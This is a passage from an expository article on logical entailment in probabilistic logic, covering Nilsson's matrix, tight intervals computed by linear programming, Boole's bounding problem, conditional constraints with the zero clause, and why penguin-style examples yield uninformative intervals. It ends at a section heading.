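# Logical entailment and default inference in probabilistic logic

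## Possible worlds, probability and entailment

Probabilistic logic is the study of what follows from statements about probability. Its premises are statements such as "the probability of rain tomorrow is 0.9", and its conclusions are statements of the same kind, usually that another probability lies between two numbers. Philosophers, mathematicians, operations researchers and artificial intelligence researchers have all worked on it. In the 1980s, artificial intelligence researchers wanted a principled way for expert systems (programs that apply rules obtained from specialists) to use uncertain rules.

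In the standard sense used in probabilistic logic, a conclusion follows from premises only if it holds under every assignment of probabilities that agrees with them. This strict notion extends the classical idea of a valid argument, and it never leads from true premises to a false conclusion. However, it often supports only the vague conclusion that a probability lies between 0 and 1. Later work has therefore added principles of default reasoning. Under these principles, a subclass inherits what holds of the wider class, information about the narrower class takes priority where the two conflict, and irrelevant facts make no difference. Readers can see what these principles add only by comparing them with the strict notion.

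### Worlds and weights

In classical logic an argument is valid if its premises cannot all be true while its conclusion is false. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Logic and Probability* (2013) gives this example: if it will rain tomorrow, I will get wet; it will rain tomorrow; so I will get wet. To make "cannot" precise, logicians start from a finite list of basic propositions. A possible world is an assignment of true or false to every proposition on the list, so n propositions give 2ⁿ worlds. Each formula built from the propositions with "not", "and", "or" and "if" is either true or false in each world. A set of premises entails a conclusion if the conclusion is true in every world where all the premises are true.

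Let P stand for "it will rain tomorrow" and Q for "I will get wet". The formula P⊃Q is the "if" of elementary logic, false only where P is true and Q is false. There are four worlds, one for each combination of truth values of P and Q. The last two columns of the table give two sets of weights, used below.

| World | P | Q | P⊃Q | First weighting | Second weighting |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
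| w₁ | true | true | true | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| w₂ | true | false | false | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| w₃ | false | true | true | 0.1 | 0 |
| w₄ | false | false | true | 0 | 0.1 |

P and P⊃Q are both true only in w₁, and Q is true there too. So P and P⊃Q together entail Q, which is modus ponens.

Now suppose we do not know which world is actual. A probabilistic interpretation is a probability distribution over the possible worlds, so each world has a weight of at least 0 and the weights add up to 1. The probability of a formula is the sum of the weights of the worlds where it is true. Under the first weighting, P has probability 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9, P⊃Q has 0.8 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.9, and Q has 0.8 + 0.1 = 0.9. Under the second, P and P⊃Q again have probability 0.9, but Q has only 0.8. The probabilities of P and P⊃Q therefore do not determine the probability of Q.

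The usual laws of probability follow from the definition. A formula that is true in every world has probability 1, a contradiction has probability 0, logically equivalent formulas have equal probabilities, and the probabilities of a formula and its negation add up to 1. The classical truth values of P and Q always determine the truth value of P∧Q, but their probabilities do not always determine its probability. For example, if P and Q each have probability 0.5, P∧Q has probability 0.5 when w₁ and w₄ share all the weight, and probability 0 when w₂ and w₃ do. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this is why Alfred Tarski and Ernest Adams denied that probabilities are generalized truth values.

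### Nilsson's matrix

Most later work in artificial intelligence starts from the version of these ideas developed by Nils Nilsson, a computer scientist at Stanford. In *Probabilistic Logic*, Nilsson (1986) asked how modus ponens changes when its premises are uncertain.

He began with the sentences whose probabilities are in play, here P, P⊃Q and Q. Three sentences have eight combinations of true and false on paper, but half of those are impossible (P and P⊃Q cannot be true with Q false, for instance). Nilsson found the possible ones with a tree that branches on one sentence at a time, closing off a branch as soon as it became inconsistent. Four combinations survive. With 1 for true and 0 for false, they are the columns of a matrix V:

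| | column 1 | column 2 | column 3 | column 4 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| P | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| P⊃Q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Q | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Here each column corresponds to one world of the earlier table. If there were other basic propositions, each column would stand for all the worlds that give the three sentences the same truth values. Grouping worlds this way loses no relevant information, because only the total weight of each group matters.

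Let p₁ to p₄ be the weights of the four columns. Nilsson stacked them in a vector **P** and the probabilities of the three sentences in a vector Π, and wrote the relation between them as Π = V**P**. Multiplied out, with the requirement that the weights sum to 1, the equation amounts to:

- p(P) = p₁ + p₂
- p(P⊃Q) = p₁ + p₃ + p₄
- p(Q) = p₁ + p₃
- p₁ + p₂ + p₃ + p₄ = 1

The limits on p(Q) are now a matter of simple algebra. The second line exceeds the third by p₄, which is never negative, so p(Q) is at most p(P⊃Q). Adding the first two lines and subtracting the fourth leaves p₁, so p₁ = p(P) + p(P⊃Q) − 1, and p(Q) is at least p₁. Together:

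p(P⊃Q) + p(P) − 1 ≤ p(Q) ≤ p(P⊃Q)

If both premises have probability 0.9, the probability of Q lies between 0.8 and 0.9. These bounds are tight, since the two weightings in the first table reach them. If both premises have probability 1, Q must also have probability 1, as in classical modus ponens.

The gap between the limits is 1 − p(P), the probability that it does not rain. This is because P⊃Q is true in every world without rain, whether or not Q is true, so the premises don't determine Q there. If P has probability 0.5 and P⊃Q still has 0.9, the interval for Q is [0.4, 0.9].

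Nilsson also described the construction geometrically. Each column of V is a point in three-dimensional space, and the four points are the corners of a solid. A triple of probabilities for P, P⊃Q and Q is consistent exactly when it lies in that solid. Fixing the first two probabilities defines a line, and the ends of the segment inside the solid are the limits on p(Q). If the line misses the solid, the premises' probabilities are inconsistent. For example, P cannot have probability 0.3 while P⊃Q has 0.5, because P⊃Q is true wherever P is false and so has probability at least 0.7.

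The method also works for sentences with "some" and "all", provided one can tell which combinations of truth values are consistent. Nilsson took "something is P" and "every P is Q" as premises and "something is Q" as the conclusion. The lower limit is still the sum of the premises' probabilities minus 1, but the upper limit is now always 1, because something may be Q even where "every P is Q" is false. With both premises at 0.9, the interval is [0.8, 1].

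### Logical entailment and the tight interval

Nilsson described a logic whose truth values are numbers between 0 and 1. Haddawy and Frisch (1987), in *Convergent Deduction for Probabilistic Logic*, kept his worlds and weights but put the numbers inside the sentences. A sentence of their language states that the probability of a formula φ lies in an interval [l,u]. The sentence is true in a given probabilistic interpretation if the probability of φ lies in that interval, and false otherwise. For example, "the probability of Q is between 0.8 and 0.9" is true under both weightings of the first table, while "the probability of Q is at least 0.85" is true only under the first weighting. Haddawy and Frisch called the result "a two-valued logic that explicitly talks about probabilities". Since no formula has a truth value such as 0.9, this logic avoids the worry about generalized truth values.

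Entailment can then keep its classical definition, with probabilistic interpretations in place of worlds. A probabilistic interpretation satisfies a set of statements if all of them are true in it. The set logically entails another statement if that statement is true in every probabilistic interpretation that satisfies the set. The relation is also called model-theoretic entailment and, in some papers, 0-entailment.

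A set of premises usually entails many intervals for the same formula. If it entails [0.8, 0.9] for Q, it also entails [0.7, 0.95], and any set of premises entails [0, 1]. The narrowest entailed interval is the most informative and is called the tight interval. Haddawy and Frisch proved that it always exists. If no interpretation satisfies the premises, they are inconsistent and the tight interval is the empty one, usually written [1,0]. Otherwise, the values that the probability of φ takes in the satisfying interpretations form a nonempty set of real numbers between 0 and 1. Any such set has a greatest lower bound and a least upper bound, and the interval between them is the smallest one that contains the whole set.

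If two interpretations satisfy the premises, so does any weighted average of them, and the probability of φ in that average is the same weighted average of its two values. Every value strictly between the ends of the tight interval is therefore the probability of φ in some satisfying interpretation, and with premises of this kind the ends are too. If the tight interval for Q is [0.8, 0.9], someone who accepts the premises can consistently give Q any probability in that range, but none outside it.

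Finding the ends is a linear program, that is, the problem of making a sum as small or as large as possible while its variables obey linear equations and inequalities. The variables are the weights of the worlds. Hooker (2019), in *A Brief Tour of Logic and Optimization*, works an example with three basic propositions A, B and C. The probabilities of A, A⊃B and B⊃C are 0.9, 0.8 and 0.4, and the question is how probable C is. There are eight worlds and so eight unknown weights. The program is:

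- minimise, and then maximise, the total weight of the four worlds where C is true
- the four worlds where A is true have total weight 0.9
- the six worlds where A⊃B is true have total weight 0.8
- the six worlds where B⊃C is true have total weight 0.4
- all eight weights add up to 1, and none is negative

The minimum is 0.1 and the maximum 0.4, so the tight interval for C is [0.1, 0.4]. The general case looks the same. Hansen, Jaumard and colleagues (1999), in *Probabilistic Satisfiability with Imprecise Probabilities*, write one row for each premise and one column for each of the 2ⁿ worlds, with a 1 where the premise is true in the world and a 0 where it is false. If a premise gives an interval instead of a single number, its row has to lie between two bounds, and the problem remains linear. (The number of columns is the main obstacle in practice, and doubles with every new proposition.)

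One can also derive probability bounds by applying one inference rule at a time. Haddawy and Frisch turned Nilsson's bound into a rule for intervals. If the probability of A lies in [x,y] and that of A⊃B in [u,v], the probability of B is at least the larger of 0 and x + u − 1, and at most v. In Hooker's example, the rule first gives [0.7, 0.8] for B and then [0.1, 0.4] for C, the same answer as the linear program. Their rule for conjunctions, however, uses only the intervals of the two conjuncts, so if A has probability 0.5, the rule gives [0, 0.5] for "A and not A", whose probability is 0. The interval that such rules give always contains the tightest possible one, but may be wider.

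The best-known general result on uncertain premises is a theorem Patrick Suppes proved in 1966. If the uncertainty of a sentence is 1 minus its probability, then the uncertainty of a valid argument's conclusion cannot exceed the sum of the premises' uncertainties. For modus ponens with both premises at 0.9, the sum is 0.1 + 0.1 = 0.2, so Q has probability at least 0.8, which is exactly Nilsson's lower limit. But the sum can be much larger than the conclusion's greatest possible uncertainty. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy considers four premises A, B, C and D, with probabilities 10/11, 9/11, 9/11 and 7/11, and the conclusion "A, and B or C". Adding the four uncertainties gives an upper bound of 9/11 on the conclusion's uncertainty. Leaving out D, which the argument does not need, lowers the bound to 5/11. A refinement by Adams, which gives less weight to premises that can stand in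 for each other, lowers it to 3/11. This is the true maximum, because the conclusion fails only if A is false or if B and C are both false, which can happen with probability at most 1/11 + 2/11. A linear program finds this maximum without any analysis of which premises matter. It also finds the upper limit on the conclusion's probability, giving a tight interval of [8/11, 10/11].

Premises can determine a formula's probability exactly, restrict it to a range, or leave it unconstrained. If "A or B" has probability 6/7 and A⊃B has probability 5/7, then B has probability 4/7 in every satisfying interpretation, and the tight interval is a single point. Premises that have no logical connection with a formula leave its interval at [0, 1]. Nilsson read the width of the interval as a measure of ignorance. He observed that someone with good reason to think a treatment works in half of all cases knows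 more than someone who has no idea whether it works, and the intervals [0.5, 0.5] and [0, 1] distinguish the two situations. He also tried ways of choosing a single distribution, including maximum entropy, but the entailment relation does not depend on any such choice.

A new premise can rule out some of the satisfying interpretations but can never add any, so the tight interval can shrink but can never move to values that the earlier premises had excluded. Nilsson made this point in reply to proposals to use probability for nonmonotonic reasoning, in which a new premise can remove an earlier conclusion. He wrote that probabilistic entailment "is actually monotonic".

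### From Boole to Nilsson

The idea long predates its use in artificial intelligence. *George Boole and the Development of Probability Theory* counts 155 of the 424 pages in Boole's *The Laws of Thought* (1854) as devoted to probability. Boole asked both of the questions that a linear program answers, namely when given probabilities are consistent and what limits they place on a further probability. He called the conditions for consistency "conditions of possible experience". Hansen and colleagues credit him with solving the case of unconditional probabilities, by an elimination procedure close to one that is now standard for systems of linear inequalities.

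But Boole also wanted single numbers as answers, and the data did not always determine one. In one of his problems, two causes have probabilities c₁ and c₂. An event E accompanies the first cause with probability p₁ and the second with probability p₂, and E never occurs without at least one of them. The problem is to find the probability of E. Boole's answer was a root of a quadratic equation. Henry Wilbraham, a Cambridge mathematician, replied within months that the problem has no single answer. The probability of E is c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ minus the probability that E occurs together with both causes, which the data do not fix. Wilbraham identified two equations that Boole had tacitly assumed to get a definite result, and he thought one of them "not only arbitrary but eminently anomalous". Boole answered that he had stated his principles openly and that nobody had proved any of his solutions wrong.

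Hugh McColl illustrated the disagreement with a numerical example in 1880. Let the causes have probabilities 0.1 and 0.2, and let E accompany them with probabilities 0.6 and 0.7. Then c₁p₁ + c₂p₂ is 0.06 + 0.14 = 0.2, and the part to subtract can be anything from 0 to 0.06, so the tight interval for E is [0.14, 0.2]. Boole's formula gives about 0.191, which is possible but not entailed by the premises. McColl then added two assumptions, that the causes are independent and that E is more probable when both are present than when only one is. The probability of E then lies between 0.18 and 0.186, so Boole's value is wrong. Wilbraham's complaint applies to any method that gives a sharper answer than the premises warrant, because the method has added an assumption that may be false in the case at hand.

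Little came of this side of Boole's work for about a century. The logician Theodore Hailperin, who did most to recover it, wrote that Boole's ideas on probability "were simply by-passed by the history of the subject". Van der Gaag quotes this judgement in *Partially Specified Probability Measures in Expert Systems* before building on Hailperin's reconstruction. From 1965 onwards Hailperin recast Boole's problem as a linear program. Others, including Adams and Levine, Bruno and Gilio, and Nilsson, reached the same formulation. Nilsson's references include Adams and Levine but neither Boole nor Hailperin. Optimisation researchers still study Boole's problem. *Boole's probability bounding problem, linear programming aggregations, and nonnegative quadratic pseudo-Boolean functions* (Boros and Lee, 2021) derives better bounds from smaller programs that approximate Hailperin's.

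Soon after Nilsson's paper, logicians gave his approach a full formal language. In *A logic for reasoning about probabilities*, Fagin, Halpern and Megiddo (1988) allowed statements that compare probabilities, such as that one event is at least twice as probable as another. They described the main case of their logic as essentially a formalization of the propositional part of Nilsson's. In the longer 1990 version, the basic statements are linear inequalities a₁Pr(φ₁) + … + aₙPr(φₙ) ≥ b, which one can negate and combine like any other sentences. This language can express many claims about conditional probability. For example, if P has a probability above zero, the claim that Q has probability at least 0.9 given P becomes Pr(P∧Q) − 0.9·Pr(P) ≥ 0.

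## What a conditional constraint says

Rewriting the claim that Q has probability at least 0.9 given P as a linear inequality required assuming that P has a probability above zero. The conditional probability of Q given P is the ratio Pr(Q∧P)/Pr(P), which is undefined when Pr(P) = 0. A logic with statements about conditional probability therefore needs a rule for this case, and the choice of rule affects which conclusions follow from which premises.

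### The truth condition

A conditional constraint is an expression (ψ|φ)[l,u], where φ and ψ are formulas and l and u are numbers between 0 and 1. The condition φ stands after the bar. For example, (legs|bird)[0.95,1] means that the probability of having legs, given being a bird, is at least 0.95. A probabilistic interpretation Pr satisfies (ψ|φ)[l,u] if

Pr(φ) = 0, or l ≤ Pr(ψ∧φ)/Pr(φ) ≤ u.

Unconditional statements are a special case. If ⊤ is a formula that is true in every world, (ψ|⊤)[l,u] means that the probability of ψ lies between l and u.

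In the first weighting in the rain table, P ("it will rain tomorrow") has probability 0.9 and P∧Q ("it will rain and I will get wet") has probability 0.8. The conditional probability of Q given P is therefore 0.8/0.9, or about 0.889. This interpretation satisfies (Q|P)[0.85,0.9] but not (Q|P)[0.9,1].

Lukasiewicz (1999), in *Probabilistic Deduction with Conditional Constraints over Basic Events*, states the same condition without a division:

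l·Pr(φ) ≤ Pr(ψ∧φ) ≤ u·Pr(φ)

If φ has positive probability, dividing by that probability gives back the ratio. If φ has probability 0, so does ψ∧φ, and the inequalities become 0 ≤ 0 ≤ 0, which is true. Every term is a sum of world weights multiplied by a fixed number, so a conditional constraint adds two linear inequalities, which the linear programs used for unconditional premises can include unchanged.

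### When the condition has probability zero

The first half of the truth condition, Pr(φ) = 0, is the zero clause. Without it, a conditional constraint would have no truth value in interpretations where φ has probability 0. Norman (2013), in *Probability Distinguishes Different Types of Conditional Statements*, warns against hiding this problem by cancelling terms. If P has probability x and Q has probability y given P, the ratio of Pr(P ∧ Q) to Pr(P) is xy/x. Cancelling x to get y is valid only when x is not 0, because 0/0 has no definite value.

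The zero clause makes a constraint true whenever φ has probability zero. This matches the usual treatment of "all" in logic, where "all unicorns are white" is true if there are no unicorns. If a constraint were false when φ has probability zero, (fly|unicorn)[0,0.05] would entail that unicorns have a positive probability, and nobody could state a rule about a class while leaving open whether the class has any members. Each constraint would also require Pr(φ) > 0, a strict inequality, which linear programs do not handle exactly. Norman's software replaces such requirements with "at least ε" for a small number ε, such as 0.001.

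The cost is that an interpretation in which φ is impossible satisfies every constraint conditional on φ. If unicorns have probability zero, (white|unicorn)[1,1] and (white|unicorn)[0,0] are both true. Two constraints that look contradictory can therefore be consistent. Suppose someone accepts both (ψ|φ)[0.9,1] and (ψ|φ)[0,0.1]. In product form they give

0.9·Pr(φ) ≤ Pr(ψ∧φ) ≤ 0.1·Pr(φ),

which is possible only if Pr(φ) = 0. So the two premises do not contradict each other, but together they entail that φ is impossible. They become inconsistent only when a further premise gives φ a positive probability.

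The definition of the tight interval has to allow for this. For Pr(ψ|φ), only the satisfying interpretations *in which φ has a positive probability* count. If there are none, the tight interval is the empty one, [1,0], and the premises entail (ψ|φ)[l,u] for every choice of l and u. With unconditional statements, [1,0] was a sign that the premises were inconsistent. With conditional ones, it may mean only that they rule out φ. (Sensible-looking rules about classes and subclasses can have this effect, as a later section explains.)

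The negation of (ψ|φ)[l,u] is true only if φ has a positive probability and the ratio lies outside the interval. Denying that at least 95% of birds have legs therefore implies that there are birds. Lukasiewicz's *Nonmonotonic Probabilistic Logics between Model-Theoretic Probabilistic Logic and Probabilistic Logic under Coherence* uses the negation of (φ|⊤)[0,0] to express that φ is possible.

### Why the material conditional will not do

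The constraint (Q|P)[0.9,1] means that Q has probability at least 0.9 given P. This is different from requiring the material conditional P⊃Q, which Nilsson used for uncertain rules, to have probability at least 0.9. If P has probability x and Q has probability y given P, then P⊃Q is false only in the worlds where P is true and Q is false, which have total weight x(1 − y). Its probability is therefore 1 − x + xy, the formula that Norman gives. Suppose the chance of rain is 0.1 and I am certain to stay dry if it rains, so that x = 0.1 and y = 0. The material conditional "if it rains, I will get wet" still has probability 0.9, because it is true in every world without rain, and those worlds have total weight 0.9.

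Subtracting y from 1 − x + xy leaves (1 − x)(1 − y), which is never negative. The material conditional is therefore always at least as probable as Q given P, and the two probabilities are equal only if P is certain or Q is certain given P. For a fixed y, the gap is widest when P is rare, and rules about rare conditions are often the important ones.

The two also behave differently when we replace a rule with its contrapositive. P⊃Q is logically equivalent to ¬Q⊃¬P, so both always have the same probability, which is 0.9 in the first weighting of the rain table. In that weighting, the probability of Q given P is about 0.889, but the probability of ¬P given ¬Q is 0, because it rains in the only world with nonzero weight where I stay dry.

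A conditional constraint can support a different conclusion from a constraint on the corresponding material implication. In an example from Lukasiewicz's 1999 paper, all ostriches are birds, Tweety is a bird with probability at least 0.9, and Tweety is an ostrich with probability at least 0.8 given that she is a bird. The tight interval for the probability that Tweety is an ostrich is [0.72, 1], where 0.72 is 0.9 × 0.8. If the last premise were instead that "bird ⊃ ostrich" has probability at least 0.8, Nilsson's lower bound would be 0.9 + 0.8 − 1 = 0.7.

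No other formula built from P and Q has the right probability in every case either. Suppose the three worlds in the rain table where at least one of P and Q is true each have probability 1/3. Every formula then has probability 0, 1/3, 2/3 or 1. But P is true in two of these worlds and Q in one of those two, so the probability of Q given P is 1/2, which no formula matches. The philosopher David Lewis proved a general result of this kind, known as his triviality result. *Deterministic Bayesian Logic* states that one cannot construct such a conditional "within the same Boolean space" as the events it connects.

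Conditional constraints avoid the problem because the bar in (ψ|φ) only marks which two probabilities to divide. It is not a connective, so ψ|φ cannot appear inside a larger formula. Another tradition, which goes back to the mathematician Bruno de Finetti, treats ψ|φ as an object in its own right, called a conditional event. A conditional event is true in a world where φ and ψ both hold, false where φ holds without ψ, and indeterminate where φ fails. Sanfilippo, Gilio and colleagues (2019), in *Probabilities of conditionals and previsions of iterated conditionals*, work in this tradition and allow conditionals inside conditionals. They avoid Lewis's result by giving up the principle that "if A, then if B then C" is equivalent to "if A and B, then C".

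### Strict rules and rules with exceptions

For the interval [1,1], the product form becomes Pr(ψ∧φ) = Pr(φ), so the worlds where φ is true and ψ is false have probability 0. The constraint (bird|penguin)[1,1] therefore expresses the strict rule "all penguins are birds" and is equivalent to giving penguin⊃bird probability 1. Similarly, (ψ|φ)[0,0] expresses "no φ is ψ". *Probabilistic Logic Programming under Inheritance with Overriding* (Lukasiewicz, 2001) calls constraints of these two forms classical and all others purely probabilistic.

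A strict rule that penguins are birds gives weight 0 to every world containing a penguin that is not a bird. The constraint (legs|bird)[0.95,1] limits the total weight of the worlds with a legless bird to at most 5% of the weight of all the bird worlds. It doesn't exclude any single world. For instance, a world with a legless bird can have weight 0.05 if worlds in which the bird has legs have the other 0.95. The constraint also doesn't restrict how weight is spread among the legless-bird worlds, so all of it may fall on worlds where the bird is yellow, or where it is a penguin.

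### Proportions and degrees of belief

Lukasiewicz's *Probabilistic Default Reasoning with Conditional Constraints* uses conditional constraints to express both statistical, or objective, knowledge and degrees of belief. Statistical knowledge is about a class, as in "at least 95% of birds have legs", and observers could check it by counting, while a degree of belief is how sure someone is of a statement about one individual, such as "Tweety is a bird". Whether it is legitimate to write both as conditional constraints depends on what the weights measure.

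Halpern (1989), in *An Analysis of First-Order Logics of Probability*, distinguished two kinds of probability statement. He interpreted "the probability that a randomly chosen bird flies is greater than 0.9" using a probability distribution on the domain, the set of individuals being talked about. He interpreted "the probability that Tweety flies is greater than 0.9" using a distribution on possible worlds.

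The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy illustrates the two kinds of probability with marbles. If a vase holds five black marbles and four white ones, each equally likely to be picked, the probability of picking a black one is 5/9. This is a fact about a single world and requires no uncertainty about the vase's contents. In a second example, the vase holds four black marbles, four white ones, and a last marble that is black in one possible world and white in another. If the two worlds are equally probable, the last marble is black with probability 1/2. A distribution on the domain could not give that answer, because within each world the statement "the last marble is black" is either true or false, regardless of which marble is picked.

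Halpern's richer language keeps the two apart and allows both in one logic. Propositional conditional constraints do not mark the difference, because a basic proposition such as "bird" has no subject. One can read it in two ways:

- **As a proportion.** Each world is a combination of properties, and its weight is the share of the population that has that combination. Amarger, Dubois and Prade (1991), in *Constraint Propagation with Imprecise Conditional Probabilities*, read their statements this way. The proportion of A's that are B's is the number of things that are both, divided by the number of A's. This is a conditional probability when every member of the population has equal weight.
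- **As a degree of belief.** Each world is a way that one particular individual might be, and its weight is how strongly someone believes that the individual is like that.

Both readings obey the same mathematics, so entailment within either is unproblematic, but moving from one to the other is difficult. Amarger and colleagues answer questions about an individual by applying the proportions for the class it is known to belong to, "implicitly assuming that it is a typical element of this class". The same step is easier to see in a language with variables. Lukasiewicz (2001) writes "birds have legs with a probability of at least 0.95" as (legs(X)|bird(X))[0.95,1], which stands for one constraint about each named individual, including Tweety.

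Bacchus (1988), in *On Probability Distributions Over Possible Worlds*, argued that a statistical claim such as "more than 90% of birds fly" is about a randomly chosen bird and cannot be expressed as a constraint on every individual. Suppose we are confident that an animal c is a bird that cannot fly. Then the probability that c flies, given that c is a bird, is low. This makes the statement "for every x, x flies with probability above 0.9 given that x is a bird" false, even though more than 90% of birds may well fly. Giving the universal sentence "all birds fly" a probability above 0.9 works no better, because anyone who is more than 10% confident that a flightless bird exists must reject it.

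The penguin example that runs through this literature shows how much is at stake. Its premises are that all penguins are birds, that between 90% and 95% of birds fly, and that at most 5% of penguins fly. At least 95% of the weight on penguins is then on flightless penguins, which are also flightless birds, and flightless birds have at most 10% of the weight on birds. Hence

0.95·Pr(penguin) ≤ 0.1·Pr(bird),

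and Pr(penguin) is at most about 0.105. As a proportion this is harmless, since it means only that at most 10.5% of birds are penguins. As a belief about Tweety it is strange, because nobody who accepts the three premises could be more than 10.5% confident that Tweety is a penguin, even after seeing her.

Bacchus used an argument of this kind against Hector Geffner and Judea Pearl, who had interpreted "birds fly" as a conditional probability close to 1 for every individual. His conclusion that their reading rules out a high degree of belief in the existence of penguins is too strong. Suppose exactly one of 1,000 birds is a flightless penguin, and nobody knows which. Each bird then flies with probability 0.999, and each would be flightless if it were the penguin, so the rules hold for every individual. Yet it is certain that a penguin exists. The objection does hold for an individual that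 we have identified as a penguin.

The usual solution is to let the weights describe what someone would believe about Tweety before learning anything specific about her, as if she were a bird or other animal drawn at random. "Tweety is a penguin" then enters as the condition φ of the question rather than as a further premise with probability 1. The initial probability of "penguin" can be low, because the answer depends only on the relative weights of the penguin worlds. This approach assumes that φ includes all the relevant facts known about Tweety. If we also know that she has a broken wing, the proportion of penguins that fly is no longer enough to determine what to believe about her.

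### Computing a tight interval for a ratio

Finding the tight interval for (ψ|φ) means minimising and maximising Pr(ψ∧φ)/Pr(φ). The premises are linear in the weights of the worlds, but this objective is a ratio of two sums. Amarger and colleagues remove the ratio by dividing the weight of every world by Pr(φ), a substitution due to Charnes and Cooper (1962). The new weights y no longer add up to 1, but they have three useful properties.

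- The total weight of the φ worlds is exactly 1.
- The ratio to be optimised becomes simply the total weight of the worlds where φ and ψ are both true.
- The premises keep their form, because dividing both sides of l·Pr(α) ≤ Pr(β∧α) by the same positive number changes nothing.

The requirement y(φ) = 1 replaces the requirement that all weights sum to 1. The result is an ordinary linear program. Dividing the weights of any solution by their sum gives a probabilistic interpretation.

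Suppose that half of the students in a town cycle, that 80% of its cyclists are students, and that 60% of its cyclists own a raincoat. What proportion of the students own a raincoat? With S for student, C for cyclist and R for raincoat owner, the program is:

- minimise, and then maximise, y(S∧R)
- y(S) = 1
- y(S∧C) = 0.5·y(S)
- y(S∧C) = 0.8·y(C)
- y(C∧R) = 0.6·y(C)
- no weight is negative

The student cyclists have weight 0.5. They make up 80% of all cyclists, so all cyclists together have weight 0.5/0.8 = 0.625, and those who are not students have weight 0.125. Cyclists with raincoats have weight 0.6 × 0.625 = 0.375.

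The minimum occurs when as few students as possible own raincoats. All the cyclists who are not students then own one, which accounts for 0.125, and the other 0.25 has to fall on student cyclists. No student who does not cycle owns one. The maximum occurs when the whole 0.375 falls on student cyclists and every student who does not cycle owns a raincoat, which adds 0.5. The tight interval for (R|S) is therefore [0.25, 0.875]. Amarger and colleagues' formula for chains of this kind gives the same two numbers.

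The substitution assumes that φ has positive probability, as *Robust Conditional Probabilities* (2017) points out. If the premises force φ to have probability zero, no weights satisfy y(φ) = 1, so the program has no solution and the tight interval is [1,0]. *A generalized moment approach to sharp bounds for conditional expectations* (2024) extends the method from finitely many worlds to infinite spaces of outcomes.

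Setting y(S) = 1 only changes the scale, like counting per hundred students instead of per hundred residents. Non-students are still counted, and in the example the non-student cyclists help to fix both ends of the interval. Adding the premise that everyone is a student is a different operation, and it is the basis of what later sections call constraining entailment. In this town, that premise would contradict the others, because there are cyclists and a fifth of them are not students.

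## Why logical entailment is called inferentially weak

The interval for students with raincoats, [0.25, 0.875], was wide but excluded some answers. For many questions about a class and its subclasses, the tight interval is [0, 1], which is also the answer when there are no premises. Lukasiewicz wrote in 2001 that logical entailment "has often been criticized in the literature for its inferential weakness", without naming the critics. *Combining Probabilistic Logic Programming with the Power of Maximum Entropy* (Kern-Isberner and Lukasiewicz, 2002) repeated the criticism and gave [0, 1] as an example of an "uninformative interval".

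Pollock makes the same complaint from philosophy in *Probable Probabilities*. Suppose someone knows the probability of P given Q and the probability of P given R, but wants the probability of P given both. Pollock writes that the probability calculus "is of no help here", because any value between 0 and 1 is consistent with the other two. For example, suppose ten patients have a rash, ten have a cough, and nine in each group have measles. If the same patient is the one without measles in both groups, and no one else has both symptoms, the probability of measles is 90% given a rash and 90% given a cough, but 0 given both.

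One version of the complaint is about inference rules rather than entailment itself. *Belief Maintenance in Bayesian Networks* discusses statements of the form "a₁ or a₂ or … or aₙ". The probability of any one part is at most that of the whole statement, and at least that of the whole minus the sum of the probabilities of the other parts. The paper objects that the resulting bounds are "too wide" and include inconsistent values, and it finds the same fault in INFERNO, a system for uncertain reasoning that Quinlan published in 1983. A linear program avoids that fault, but it can't give a narrower interval when the tight one is [0, 1].

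### Penguins with and without legs

The usual example has two premises: all penguins are birds, and at least 95% of birds have legs. As conditional constraints, these are (bird|penguin)[1,1] and (legs|bird)[0.95,1]. Under logical entailment, the tight interval for the probability that a penguin has legs is [0, 1], although most people would say the probability is at least 0.95.

To show that the lower end really is 0, we need one probabilistic interpretation that satisfies both premises and in which no penguin has legs. Two worlds are enough:

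| World | Weight |
| --- | --- |
| a bird with legs, not a penguin | 0.95 |
| a bird without legs, a penguin | 0.05 |

Every penguin is a bird here, and exactly 95% of the weight on birds is on birds with legs. The other 0.05 is on penguins, all of them legless, so the probability that a penguin has legs is 0. Moving the 0.05 to a world where the penguin has legs raises that probability to 1, and splitting it between the two penguin worlds gives every value in between.

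The same table works for yellow birds if "yellow" replaces "penguin". If we know only that Tweety is a bird, we can conclude that she has legs with probability at least 0.95. Once we also learn that she is yellow, the interval widens to [0, 1]. Lukasiewicz regards this as a failure to ignore irrelevant information, since the premises do not mention colour.

Grosof's *Non-Monotonicity in Probabilistic Reasoning* gives a similar example about cars. One in ten cars made by the fictional Neptune Corporation breaks down within its first 1,000 miles. The proportion among Tritons, one of Neptune's models, could still be anything from 0 to 1. If we then learn that 5% of Tritons break down, the proportion among Triton station wagons could still be anything from 0 to 1. We can keep learning the figures for narrower classes, such as blue Triton station wagons and then blue ones with air conditioning,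 without ever getting a useful answer for a particular car.

The countermodel works only because penguins can be rare. Suppose instead that we know their share of all birds, s. The legless penguins are among the legless birds, so

Pr(penguin ∧ ¬legs) ≤ Pr(bird ∧ ¬legs) ≤ 0.05·Pr(bird).

Since Pr(penguin) = s·Pr(bird), dividing by Pr(penguin) shows that at most 0.05/s of the penguins are legless. The lower bound for penguins having legs is therefore

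max(0, 1 − 0.05/s).

| Penguins' share of birds, s | Lower bound for legs |
| --- | --- |
| 0.05 or less | 0 |
| 0.1 | 0.5 |
| 0.2 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0.9 |
| 1 | 0.95 |

The bound rises slowly, and penguins would have to make up five sixths of all birds to guarantee even 0.94. Most subclasses that people ask about are much smaller, and each further detail about an individual makes the subclass smaller.

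*Transitive reasoning with imprecise probabilities* (Gilio, Pfeifer and Sanfilippo, 2015) gives the general formula for exact proportions. If a proportion x of a class has some property, and a subclass makes up a proportion y of the class, then the proportion of the subclass with the property is at least (x + y − 1)/y, or 0 if that is negative. It is at most x/y, or 1 if that is larger. With x = 0.95 and y = s, the lower limit is the one just derived, and the upper limit is below 1 only if the subclass makes up more than 95% of birds. If the premise is that *at least* 95% of birds have legs, rather than exactly 95%, the upper limit is always 1.

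A premise about the subclass helps only as far as it goes. In another of Lukasiewicz's examples, between 70% and 80% of birds chirp, and at most 99% of magpies do. The tight interval for magpies is [0, 0.99], since magpies could be a small and silent minority. (A table in his *Probabilistic Default Reasoning with Conditional Constraints* has [0.7, 0.8] at this point, which is a mistake. The 2001 paper has the correct interval.)

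### Certain knowledge passes down, probabilities do not

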